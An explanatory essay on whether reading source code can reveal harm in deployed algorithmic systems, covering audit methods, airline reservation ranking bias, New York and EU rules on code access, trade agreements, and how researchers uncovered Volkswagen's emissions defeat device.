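# Can Inspecting Source Code Reveal Harmful Behaviour in Deployed Algorithmic Systems?

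## What source code is, and why people expect it to reveal harm

Source code is the text of a program as programmers write it, before other software translates it into the form that a machine runs. Programs now rank news, set prices, score welfare claims and control car engines. Regulators, courts, researchers and sometimes the companies themselves have proposed letting outsiders inspect the code of such programs for manipulation, discrimination or lawbreaking. They reason that a computer follows its instructions exactly, so anyone who can read the instructions should be able to find out what the computer does, and perhaps what its owner wanted it to do.

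Source code is only one part of a deployed system, which includes everything that produces the outputs people receive. So while it is reasonable to expect a program's code to reveal harm, that expectation can be badly wrong for a deployed system.

### From source code to a deployed system

Suppose a social network has a program that puts posts in order for each person who opens the app. Its core might look like this, in a simplified version of the programming language Python:

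```
def score(post, viewer):
    p_like, p_reply = model.predict(post, viewer)
    s = LIKE_WEIGHT * p_like + REPLY_WEIGHT * p_reply
    if spam_service.flags(post):
        s = 0
    if post.author not in viewer.follows:
        s = s * STRANGER_FACTOR
    return s
```

Someone who has never programmed can follow most of this code. For each post, the program gets the probability that the viewer will like it and the probability that the viewer will reply to it. It multiplies each probability by a number and adds the results to get the post's score. If the spam checker flags the post, the score is zero. If the viewer does not follow the person who posted it, the program scales the score up or down. The app then shows the posts with the highest scores first.

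A reader cannot work out the order of any real feed from these lines. The names in capitals stand for numbers kept in a separate configuration, including switches, thresholds and weights, which staff can change without editing the program. The ranking weights, which multiply the predicted reactions, strongly affect the order. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply. If both weights are 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.09, so A comes first. If somebody raises the reply weight to 10, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.54, so B comes first even though the code hasn't changed.

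The probabilities come from a model, and its predictions depend on learned parameters, which are numbers it acquires from training data and not ones a programmer chose individually. The spam checker is a connected service, a separate program that may belong to a different team or company, and the ranking code contains only the call to it. The ranking also depends on live data, such as which posts exist this minute, who follows whom, and what the viewer tapped on yesterday. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) read the feed code that the social network X has published and found the same kinds of parts on a much larger scale.

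Users belong on the list too, because they react to the ranking. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from YouTube. To encourage conversation, the site let uploaders mark a video as a "response" to another video, which apparently made YouTube more likely to recommend it to people who had just watched that other video. In 2012 a group of uploaders began marking videos with revealing thumbnails as responses to popular topical clips, and collected the advertising money. If enough people did this, the recommender would suggest such videos to people interested in politics, without anyone at YouTube intending it. Nobody had measured how far this went. Such behaviour is called emergent because it arises from interaction among programs, data and people, and no single line of code contains it.

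### Reading the code and watching the outputs

Computer scientists can find out what a program does in two ways. They can examine its code without running it, either by eye or with specialised software (static analysis), or they can run it and observe its output. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two ways of studying a running program. An analyst may watch it handle its ordinary inputs or may choose the inputs, which is more powerful. An analyst who chooses the inputs may do so without knowing how the program works inside (black-box testing) or may use the code to pick revealing ones (white-box testing).

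Studies of whole systems divide in the same way. A code audit examines a system by reading its source code, and a behavioural audit does so by observing its outputs. The word "audit" here comes from social science rather than accounting. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a well-known later version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and count the replies. Sandvig and colleagues proposed similar audits of internet platforms and described five designs.

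Of the five audit designs, only the code audit examines the system's source code. In a noninvasive user audit, researchers ask people what they saw on the platform, or ask them to share it. This does not interfere with the platform, but people misremember, and without controlled manipulation it is hard to tell what caused a difference. In a scraping audit, a script sends the platform repeated queries and records the responses. In a sock puppet audit, researchers use programs to imitate users, so they can give two fake accounts the same history and vary one trait. A crowdsourced audit uses paid or volunteer humans instead of programs.

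Sandvig and colleagues liked the crowdsourced design best, partly for legal reasons. They thought that scripts and fake accounts could well violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, while a person hired to do the same clicking probably would not. They rightly found this distinction absurd.

### The case for reading the code

A reader can learn a good deal even from the toy program. It rewards predicted likes and replies, but not accuracy or whether the viewer was glad to have seen the post. The reader can also see its inputs and its special rule for authors whom the viewer does not follow. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021), a survey of methods for regulators, recommends code audits for such purposes as understanding the intentions behind an algorithm and, with machine learning, the objective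 that the system optimises.

Source code can also show why a system treats people differently. A behavioural audit might find, for example, that posts by women get less reach than similar posts by men. Kroll and colleagues point out that a program may treat two inputs differently because somebody wrote a special case for one of them, because the two fall into different categories of the decision rule, or because the rule is very sensitive to small changes. These causes can look identical from outside. Four British regulators took a similar view in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022). They said that output tests can find a problem but generally do not reveal why it exists or how to fix it, so a regulator might use them as a first step before a technical audit. In one of the forum's examples, Australia's competition regulator inspected the algorithms of the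 hotel comparison site Trivago and found that the ranking favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates. A shopper could have noticed that cheap hotels ranked low, but the inspection showed that commissions were the reason.

Reading source code can reveal rules that testing misses. A program of any substantial size accepts more possible inputs than anyone could try, and testing some of them is weak evidence about the rest. A rule that applies only on one date or to one account can go untriggered through thousands of tests, but it is as visible in the source code as any other line. Reading the code also reduces the number of tests needed, because one test is enough for a whole class of inputs if the code shows that the program treats them alike.

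Source code can give much stronger evidence of intent than outputs can. If a program has a branch that treats a company's own products differently from its rivals', someone wrote it deliberately. In 2010, the economist Ben Edelman ran searches and found that Google Health came first for health-related keywords. This looked like the work of hard-coded rules that Google had publicly denied using, but searches alone could not confirm it. Source code may also matter legally. Laws in the United States and the European Union shield platforms, within limits, from liability for what their users post, but Bekavac and Mayer argue that this protection does not cover the platform's own design decisions. On that view, an auditor who traces a harm to a ranking weight or to a boost for paying accounts has evidence about what the platform itself did.

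### The case against

Sandvig and colleagues considered the code audit first and concluded that it was unlikely to work. They wrote that a disclosed algorithm is not going to contain a line that checks whether a person's race is "not Caucasian" and then calls a function named "illegal discrimination". They argued that the algorithms that affect large numbers of people are big packages of code, written by teams of engineers and too complex for anyone to interpret just by reading. These algorithms also depend more and more on personal data. If a program applies a formula with many variables, a reader cannot predict the result without plugging in a value for each. Some programs will therefore misbehave only with a particular dataset, and the discrimination then comes from the algorithm and its data together.

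Their evidence was Reddit, the discussion site, which had published most of its ranking code. Expert programmers had the relevant part in front of them and still disagreed, sharply and in public, about what it did. People who wanted to find out fed data into the code and looked at the results. Reddit also held back one piece, to keep spammers from exploiting it, and this points to another objection: publication helps whoever wants to game the system. (An escrow, in which trusted experts hold the code and the public does not, would get around that one.)

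Later surveys have repeated the central claim. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) lists among the limits of code audits that programmers rarely hard-code discrimination, which may instead emerge from machine learning. This seems right for learned models, which can discriminate by race without a "race" field if they have postcodes and surnames. But the claim applies less easily to other harms. An airline that wants its own flights at the top of a travel agent's screen has to put that preference somewhere in the system. In 1984, US regulators made airline reservation systems disclose their ranking criteria because one airline had done this. The paper containing the joke about the race check also describes Edelman's apparent hard-coded rules.

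Three years later, Kroll and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, went further, arguing that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. They were responding to legal scholars, who at the time mostly held that transparency would make automated decisions accountable.

Inspecting source code is not sufficient to reveal harm, partly because experts miss things. Heartbleed, a serious security flaw in widely used encryption software, came from a common programming error. It passed an open-source review and stayed in public code for two years, and the best commercial tools for finding that class of error missed it. Code also leaves out the program's surroundings. The same line can have a different effect at another time of day or with a different version of other software it relies on. With machine learning, the code shows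 the method of learning but not the rule that the method produced. If a system updates itself after every query, any disclosure is already out of date when it is made. A person who has lost out may also doubt that the operator used the published rule. Resolving that doubt takes build verification, a check that the program in use came from the source code that the inspectors read. Even a perfect match would not rule out manipulation when the outcome depends on chance, because the operator of a lottery can rerun an honest program until the favoured names come up.

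The point about machine learning is close to decisive for the systems it covers, but the one about expert readers is weaker. Kroll and colleagues support it with the difficulty of spotting malicious software, a task that has created a multibillion-dollar industry based largely on reviewing code samples. But customers presumably pay that industry because reviewing code catches a fair amount. The size of a codebase is also less of an obstacle than it was in 2014 or 2017. Bekavac and Mayer used Anthropic's Claude Opus models to trace references from file to file, then verified each claim about the code themselves.

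Kroll's group asked whether disclosure can demonstrate fairness, which requires ruling out every unfair rule. Most investigators instead suspect a particular abuse and only need to find evidence of it. A single damning line can be enough, provided that the inspected code is the code in use and the line is reachable, meaning that the running system can execute it. Failing to find such a line proves much less, so reading code may be better for confirming a suspected abuse than for showing that a system is fair.

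### Systems built to be checked

Kroll's group bases the "not necessary" half of the claim on a proposal to build systems from the start so that outsiders can verify what matters about them, even if parts stay secret. The group's basic goal is "procedural regularity", which means that the operator fixes and records a rule before knowing whom it will affect, then applies it to everybody. Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision, and no interested party controls the random choices.

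Kroll and colleagues apply this to the US State Department's lottery for a limited number of visas. Before the draw, the operator publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string of characters computed from the rule. The string hides the rule but would no longer match it if anybody changed the rule afterwards. After the draw, the operator supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker confirm mathematically, without seeing the rule, that the committed rule produced this result. If the random numbers also come from a fair source, the operator can no longer rerun the draw in secret. Outsiders learn more this way than they would by reading the source code.

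This is a good answer for a public agency that wants people to trust it. It helps less against an organisation with something to hide, since the organisation would have to build the tools in. Kroll and colleagues also acknowledge that applying a rule consistently does not make it just. They describe further techniques for preventing discrimination, which the law professor Pauline Kim disputed in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017). She argued that the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes and not in the code, so constraints set in advance on the decision process cannot guarantee that bias is absent. That objection applies equally to code audits.

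### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes cite a 1953 theorem by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice as proof that inspecting code is hopeless. Rice showed that, for any nontrivial property of a program's behaviour, no general procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has that property. "Behaviour" means which outputs the program gives for which inputs, regardless of how its code is written. A property is "nontrivial" if some programs have it and some do not.

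Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. Suppose a perfect checker for sexism in feeds could determine whether any given program ever lowers a post's score when the author's recorded sex changes from male to female. Given any program P and input x, we could write a new program that first runs P on x and, if P finishes, scores posts with a rule that marks them down when the author is recorded as female. This new program would be sexist exactly when P finishes, because otherwise it would never score anything. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether any program finishes on any input. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

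Rice's theorem rules out a single method that never fails on any program, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. In the toy feed, for example, we can prove that the sex of a post's author cannot change the score if the two probabilities, the spam verdict and the list of followed accounts stay the same, because no line of the function reads it. The model and the spam service could still take the author's sex into account, so an auditor should look there next. Engineers use larger proofs to establish that guidance software for aircraft and rockets will not crash. They write the software so that such proofs are possible, and a checking tool can stay within the theorem by sometimes returning "don't know". An auditor has many reasons to worry about a large feed that nobody designed with proofs in mind, but Rice's theorem is not one of the main ones.

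### How rarely researchers read code, and three questions

Despite the argument about inspecting source code, researchers have seldom tried it. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024; final version 2025) reviewed 176 peer-reviewed audits of online platforms. Of these, 87 scraped data without modelling any particular user, 48 scraped it under simulated user profiles, 32 used crowdsourcing, and one inspected source code. That audit examined mobile news apps and was possible because the apps were open source. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, an earlier review of 62 audits, Bandy (2021) called code auditing under-explored at a time when the code of more and more influential algorithms was open to the public.

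The figure of one in 176 mostly reflects limited access to code, not the merits of reading it. Urman and colleagues attribute the scarcity to large technology companies keeping their code closed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that black-box testing can go ahead even when the company barely cooperates. The review also left out systems that the public cannot use directly and, by design, covered only academic studies, whereas much of the experience with reading code comes from lawsuits, official investigations and security research.

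Each such case raises three questions: whether the code shows that harm occurs, whether it shows the cause, and whether it shows that someone intended the harm. They need separate answers because evidence for one can be useless for another. Counting whose posts get seen can establish that women are disadvantaged on the toy feed, but not why. If fewer people follow women, reading the code together with the configuration might trace the disadvantage to the factor for unfollowed authors, but that would still not show that anyone intended it. American discrimination law draws a similar distinction between disparate treatment, which is roughly deliberate, and disparate impact, where a practice burdens one group whatever its purpose. A line of code that explicitly lowered women's scores would be strong evidence of intent, even if it never ran and had harmed nobody.

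## Rules and proposals that would open code to inspection

The best-known rule that opened an algorithm to outsiders arose from a dispute over airline tickets. In 1960, American Airlines launched SABRE, a computer reservation system developed with IBM. By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the United States could use SABRE terminals to book seats on most airlines. Sandvig and colleagues recount that staff at American noticed agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen, even when another suited the customer better. A group inside the company began to exploit this habit and called its work "screen science".

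### Airline screens and the rule of 1984

Before regulation, every airline that owned a reservation system biased the display towards its own flights, according to the Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997). The Seventh Circuit appeals court's ruling in *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B* (1985) gives a hypothetical example. United flies nonstop from Denver to New York at 12:25, Frontier has an identical flight at noon, and a customer wants to leave around noon. If United's system adds a 30-minute penalty to competitors' flights, it treats Frontier's as a 12:30 departure and lists United's first. The agent can still see the real times, but many customers don't care much about a 25-minute difference. The screen also had room for only eight flights, so a penalty could push a rival's flight onto a second screen that the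 agent might never open.

Anyone reading the source code could have spotted such a penalty, because it depends on which airline operates the flight. Agents and competitors noticed the bias without the code, because the top flight was often an American one that took much longer and cost more than the alternatives. After many complaints, Congress asked for an investigation, which the Civil Aeronautics Board (then the airline regulator) and the Justice Department began in 1982. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that preferential display of American's flights was the "competitive raison d'etre" for having created the system. Investigators of algorithms rarely get such a frank statement of intent.

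In 1984 the Board forbade the systems to use an airline's identity in ranking flights. United challenged the rules in court and lost. The regulation also let anyone request a system's current criteria for selecting and ordering flights, the weight of each criterion, and the specifications its programmers had used to construct the algorithm. Sandvig and colleagues quote this clause, and a later edition of the regulation, the Department of Transportation's *Display of information* (2012), retains it.

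That is more than most current proposals would give the public. But a specification is a description of what programmers are supposed to build, not the source code, and the clause gave outsiders no way to check that the program behind the agents' screens matched the specification.

### Neutral criteria that favour the owner

The 1984 rule covered only a system's principal display, so the airlines soon got around it by offering biased secondary displays in some systems. The Department of Transportation, which had taken over from the Board, got them to agree to stop and later prohibited the practice in its rules.

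In 1986 Delta made a stranger accusation, which the Los Angeles Times' *Delta Claims Bias in American's Booking System* (1986) reported. Sabre gave a lot of weight to elapsed time, the time between a flight's departure and its arrival. Delta alleged that American kept two timetables, one with the times it really expected and another, for the reservation system, with shorter times on many competitive routes. American denied it. If Delta was right, the ranking program could have been perfectly fair and a line-by-line reading would have found nothing wrong, because the false numbers came in as data. (Delta's figure for the money at stake, $120 million a year, was only arithmetic. It assumed that each of about 50,000 terminals diverted one $200 round trip a month.)

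An owner could also choose criteria that never mention an airline but suit its own network. Apollo, the second-largest system, belonged mainly to United, US Airways and several foreign airlines. It relied heavily on the gap between the departure time a customer requested and the time a flight left. Suppose a customer asks to leave at 9:00. A connecting service leaves at 9:05 and takes six hours, while a one-stop flight with no change of plane leaves at 9:40 and takes four. Ranking by the gap puts the connection first, although it arrives 85 minutes later.

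United and US Airways ran hub-and-spoke networks, which produce many connecting flights. Alaska Airlines and Midwest Express did not, and their single-plane flights dropped down the list. Alaska estimated that it could lose $15 million a year in revenue, and Midwest Express several million. The travel agents' trade association complained that agents should not have to search through five screens to find the better flight.

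Someone with Apollo's criteria and weights could have seen that departure time dominated the ranking, but they would also have needed the competing timetables to see who gained from this. The Department made its case with examples of actual displays, where the effect was visible, and the criteria explained why it occurred. Intent was harder to establish, because any such criterion has an obvious innocent purpose. American once asked the Department to reduce other systems' use of elapsed time. Its likely motive could be found in its internal documents, which showed that ranking by elapsed time tended to push American's flights down.

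Understanding Apollo's ranking did not end its use, either. The Department questioned its fairness in 1994, but Galileo, the company that operated Apollo, kept it. Three years later the Department ruled that every display must either use elapsed time as a significant factor in selecting flights or rank single-plane flights above connections. It had previously hesitated to regulate neutral criteria, partly because it reasonably doubted that there was one best way to display flights. For example, travellers generally prefer to connect within one airline, so ranking those connections higher can serve both the customer and the system's owner. It can also push a small airline's flights far down the display, and Frontier complained that this happened to its connections with United at Denver.

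The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) scrapped most of the rules and set the rest to expire that July. By then US airlines had sold off their systems. The Federal Register's *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections III* (2016) restored a ban only on undisclosed bias. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, currently allows a website to favour particular airlines if a notice at the top of each results page discloses this. Cranky Flier's *American Sues Sabre to Stop Being Biased and Sloppy* describes how American later relied on a contract to sue Sabre, which it no longer owned, for displaying its flights unfairly.

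### Pasquale's experts in escrow

In 2010 the law professor Frank Pasquale proposed giving access to far fewer people than the airline rule, which opened the criteria to anybody. Search engines argue that spammers would exploit a published ranking method, so Pasquale suggested "qualified transparency", in which trusted experts examine an algorithm and report on suspect practices while the details stay secret. A council of engineers and lawyers would assist US regulators and might inspect material in a reading room without taking copies away. Pasquale cited as one precedent the US court that oversees intelligence surveillance, arguing that if it can safely handle national security secrets, a similar body could handle a search engine's.

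Sandvig and colleagues saw another advantage in making inspection routine. Companies would expect it but might not know what the inspectors were looking for, whereas a subpoena would reveal that. They still expected the idea to fail because of their doubts about reading code, but much of that objection would not apply to a council that could also run the code on real data. A bigger weakness is that everyone else would have to trust the council's findings. When programmers disagreed about Reddit's published code, others could at least read and test the same code themselves.

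### New York City's bill to publish code

In August 2017, New York City council member James Vacca proposed a bill covering city agencies that use algorithms to target services, impose penalties or police people. According to the summary in the NYU Privacy Research Group's *New York City Council Hearing on Algorithmic Transparency Bill*, these agencies would have had to publish the source code. They would also have had to run data submitted by members of the public through the algorithm and return the results, which would have let New Yorkers test the algorithm's behaviour as well as read its code. According to NYU ITP's *A Case for Clarity in the Age of Algorithmic Injustice*, the proposal would have added just 71 words to the city's open data law.

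In Route Fifty's *New York City moves to create accountability for algorithms* (2017), Vacca credits the news organisation ProPublica, which had investigated racial bias in software that scores criminal defendants. The October hearing on the bill drew so many people that it moved to a larger room. The NYCLU, the city's main civil liberties group, urged the council to pass the bill. The Sunlight Foundation's *New York City commits to open data and open code* (2017) describes the opposition. City officials testified that the bill raised serious security concerns and covered the inner workings of all city software. They added that "the code is such a small part of decision-making". If so, that is a reason to disclose more than the code. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members included Google and Facebook, called the bill unworkable because it could force companies to reveal confidential information.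 Fordham IPLJ's *New York City's Push for Accountable Algorithms* (2018) adds that vendors might have refused to supply the city, and that most of the public cannot read source code.

Some people who shared Vacca's aims also questioned the focus on source code. The law professor Ellen Goodman argued in Government Technology's *Could New York City's AI Transparency Bill Be a Model* that independent auditors could test software for bias without the city disclosing the source code, and that the city could write transparency into its contracts from the start. The computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich, who joined the later task force, said that publishing source code helps but is sometimes unnecessary.

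In December 2017 the New York City Council passed a much weaker version, which dropped both the publication of code and the public's right to test it. It became law the next month without the mayor's signature. *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2017) set up a task force to recommend how agencies might explain their decisions, check for disproportionate effects on protected groups and publish technical information "where appropriate". It did not require anyone to follow the recommendations or disclose proprietary information.

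The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) delivered its report in November. A month later, Nextgov's *New York Just Set a 'Dangerous Precedent' on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019) reported that campaigners were still asking governments for source code and training data, and that technology firms were still resisting.

### The EU's access powers

European Union law is closer to Pasquale's model than to Vacca's. Public authorities can inspect algorithms in confidence, but for many systems they can see the source code only as a last resort.

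The AI Act of 2024 puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. Article 74(13) lets a national market surveillance authority, the kind of body that polices products on sale, obtain the source code of a high-risk system by reasoned request, on two conditions. Seeing the code must be necessary to assess whether the system complies with the Act's requirements, and the authority must have exhausted tests, audits and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. The European Commission's 2021 draft contained only the first condition.

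This order makes sense for a learned model, because an inspector will usually learn more from the training data and test results than from the code. But tests can easily miss a deliberately hidden rule, so in that case the code should come first. An authority with a specific suspicion could argue that tests had proved insufficient, but it would have to do so before seeing the evidence in the code.

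Article 74 began to apply on 2 August 2026, but there is little to enforce under it yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. Social media feeds are not on the high-risk list. The European Parliament wanted to add those of the largest platforms, but the final text left them out.

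Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It may do so to judge compliance, when the documents it has requested are not enough, or to investigate Union-wide risks. The Commission may request access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Unlike Article 74(13), it does not require the Commission to exhaust other tests first. The Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026.

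The Digital Services Act, the relevant law for feeds, has applied to the largest platforms and search engines since 2023. Article 40 requires them to give the Commission or the responsible national regulator the data needed to check compliance and, on request, to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms, including recommender systems. Approved researchers can also get data to study systemic risks, under detailed rules in force since October 2025. A platform can ask for changes to a researcher's request if granting it would expose trade secrets or create serious security weaknesses.

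Article 69 lets the Commission inspect a company's premises, with outside experts if it wants, and demand access to and explanations of its IT systems and algorithms. Article 72 lets it order similar access to databases and algorithms while monitoring compliance, without an inspection. A company that refuses can be fined up to 1% of its annual worldwide turnover. Neither article contains the words "source code", but access to an algorithm presumably includes the code in at least some cases.

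No authority is publicly known to have obtained source code under any of these articles. The Commission came closest in January 2025, when it asked X for internal documents about its recommender system and recent changes to it, ordered the company to keep documents about future changes, and requested access to some of its commercial programming interfaces. The Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026 also rested on company documents, data and outside research. The powers may therefore be useful as a threat, but no public result shows how well code inspection works under them.

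### Trade agreements that keep code closed

While some governments were writing rules to open code to inspection, trade negotiators were drafting limits on governments' power to demand it. They were concerned that a country might require a foreign company to hand over its source code before entering the market, then pass the code to local competitors. Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in force since 2020, is a strong version of these limits. It bars each country from requiring access to source code owned by a person of another member country, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software.

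The second paragraph makes an exception that lets a regulator or court require a company to preserve the code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court proceeding, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. An authority that suspects a particular abuse could use this exception, but it is much less clear that the exception would permit a standing rule requiring companies to open every system's code before selling it. A rule like the airline one, which gave specifications to any person who asked, would probably breach the article if it applied to a Canadian system. The article would not have stopped New York's bill from covering software that the city bought, because the USMCA's digital trade chapter does not cover government procurement.

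In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a clause limiting governments' power to demand source code in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying that it needed room to regulate technology companies. The text produced by those talks in 2024 has no source-code rule. But the United States' October 2025 agreement with Malaysia bars Malaysia from requiring American companies to hand over source code as a condition of doing business there. Britain and India included a source-code article in their July 2025 trade agreement. The EU's digital trade agreement with Singapore, signed in May 2025 and in force since February 2026, also has one, with exceptions that preserve access for regulators and courts. The EU almost certainly needed those exceptions because of the powers in its own AI Act.

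### Formulas, explanations and demands for data

A person who has lost out because of an automated decision usually wants a reason rather than the code an inspector might want. The EU's Court of Justice considered this difference in February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that the customer was not creditworthy enough. The customer asked for "meaningful information about the logic involved", which EU data protection law entitles people to receive about such decisions.

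The Court held that neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy that right, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. The company has to explain which personal data it used and how, in terms the person can understand. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result. In the toy feed from the previous section, the company would tell an author that their post would have scored twice as high if the viewer had followed them, instead of sending the author the function. Such an answer is useful, but because it comes from the company, somebody still has to check that it is true, and may need the formula to do so. The Court partly provided for this by requiring a company that claims the information contains trade secrets to give it to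 the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

Even an expert can misread a disclosed formula. A program can discriminate by race without a "race" field. Conversely, Yoo (2024) points out in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* that a program may need to adjust explicitly for a protected characteristic to correct for biased training data. Somebody searching the code for "race" would find that adjustment and might report it as discrimination.

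Companies also fight demands for much less than their source code. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 gives the communications regulator, Ofcom, broad powers to demand information from platforms, including live demonstrations of how their algorithms work. In 2026 Meta, X and TikTok asked a London court to strike down Ofcom's demands for data on their content moderation, calling them "extremely onerous", according to Law360's *Ofcom Data Demand Exceeds Its Powers, Tech Giants Say*. Behavioural audits rely on this kind of data, so the companies' resistance affects people who prefer to examine a system's outputs as much as those who want to read its code.

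### Trade secrets, security and gaming

Companies' most familiar objection is that code loses its value once competitors can read it. American trading firms raised a similar objection when a US regulator proposed in 2015 to inspect their code without a subpoena. Yoo also raises a constitutional problem. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets a company has given it. Yoo suggests the government might therefore have to pay the owners each time it turned over an algorithm in response to a subpoena.

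That seems too pessimistic, at least for new purchases. The Court saw a possible claim only for data that Monsanto had submitted while the law promised confidentiality, not for data it submitted later, knowing that the government might disclose it. A city that requires inspection in its purchasing terms, as Goodman recommended, has a stronger legal position than one that demands the code of a program it has already bought.

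Confidential review by a regulator also removes much of the commercial objection, because competitors don't see the code unless someone leaks it. It limits the security risk as well, though opponents of the New York bill may have overstated that risk. Technologists who had worked with open-source software told the council that publishing code helps people find and fix flaws. This can be slow, as the Heartbleed flaw remained in public code for two years, but keeping the code secret would not have removed the flaw.

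Gaming is a more serious worry for some programs than for others. A spammer who knows how a filter works can write messages that pass it, as Reddit feared. A person who knows how a program calculates entitlement to a benefit can mostly only check the calculation, because the criteria are already in the law. In 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to open a program of that kind. Software that selects claimants for fraud checks falls somewhere between, since opening it could show cheats which answers avoid attention but could also show honest claimants why they are repeatedly inspected.

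When gaming is a real danger, review by a few experts is better than publishing the code. It is also better than letting only the owner see the code, because the owner may be the one gaming it. If Delta's complaint was accurate, American Airlines exploited Sabre's elapsed-time criterion, and it could learn how Sabre ranked flights without a disclosure rule because it owned the system.

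## Hidden conditions in vehicle software: Volkswagen cars and Newag trains

A new car must pass a laboratory emissions test before a manufacturer can sell it in the United States or Europe. The car is driven on a chassis dynamometer, which lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place, and follows a published schedule of speeds. The American city schedule, FTP-75, takes 31 minutes, covers 17.8 km and averages 34 km/h. Using the same schedule for every car is fair, but it also means manufacturers know exactly what a test looks like and can write engine software that recognises one.

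On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling cars with software that acted as a "defeat device", which in American law is roughly anything that weakens a car's emission controls in ordinary driving without an accepted reason, such as preventing an accident. Within days, as Scientific American reported, Volkswagen admitted that 11 million of its diesel cars had the software.

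### What the road tests found

Emissions testing led to this discovery, not code inspection. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired a team at West Virginia University to measure how European diesel cars sold in the United States performed on the road. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* (2014) describes how the team put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them over set routes in California, chosen to cover the varied conditions of big American population centres. One car also made a trip of nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the three were also tested on the dynamometer of the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator.

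Two of the three cars were Volkswagens, and the third was a BMW. The team measured nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants that diesel engines produce in large amounts. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that, on the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the amount allowed by the federal standard and the other emitted 5 to 20 times that amount. The BMW mostly met the standard. All three models must have passed the laboratory test, because the manufacturers could not have sold them otherwise.

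The team hadn't set out to catch anyone. In slides about the project, team member Thiruvengadam (2019) wrote that "serendipity played a major role" and put the award at about $69,000, roughly a third of what the university had proposed and very little for a study that helped start the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

But the measurements could not show why the cars polluted so much. Most cars lawfully contain software that changes the emission controls, for example when the engine needs more power to climb a steep hill or pull a heavy load. After the scandal broke, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. According to the University of Michigan, about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard. Their makers were open about the software responsible and said it fell under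 the legal exemptions.

So high emissions on the road could reflect cheating, a generous reading of the exemptions, or both. Careful testing can narrow this down. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* sets out a seven-step method for spotting suspicious changes in emission control by testing only the vehicle, and demonstrates it on two Mercedes-Benz cars. But testers would have to guess which conditions to vary, whereas the program contains the conditions that change the emission control.

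### Inside the engine controller

Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It* (2017), explained Volkswagen's conditions in detail. They had no source code and worked from firmware, the compiled program stored in a device, in this case the Bosch-built computer that controls the engine. They downloaded many firmware images from Volkswagen's official update website for repair shops and got others from car-tuning enthusiasts. The enthusiasts also traded Bosch's "function sheets", which document each part of the software in block diagrams. The researchers could not be certain these leaked sheets were authentic, so they checked the key parts against the firmware.

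The code that detected emissions tests was in a block whose German name means "customer-specific acoustic condition", the customer being Volkswagen. This fits Sandvig and colleagues' prediction that harmful code would not be clearly labelled as harmful.

The software treated every drive as a possible test until it could rule that out. When the engine started, it checked that the coolant, fuel and oil were between −50 and 140 °C and that the air pressure was not unusually low, which is true of nearly any start. It then tracked the distance the car had travelled against the time since the car first exceeded a set speed. For each of several test profiles, a pair of curves gave the shortest and longest distance that a car on that test could plausibly have covered by each moment. If the car strayed outside a pair of curves even once, the software ruled out that profile. Once it had ruled out all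 of them, it switched to normal driving mode. (A few other events, such as the engine passing a set number of revolutions, could also trigger the switch.)

A car driven on a motorway at a steady 110 km/h covers 18 km in ten minutes. That is more than FTP-75 covers in its full 31 minutes, so the software rules out FTP-75 well before the ten minutes are up. A car on the dynamometer stays between the curves because it is following the schedule used to draw them.

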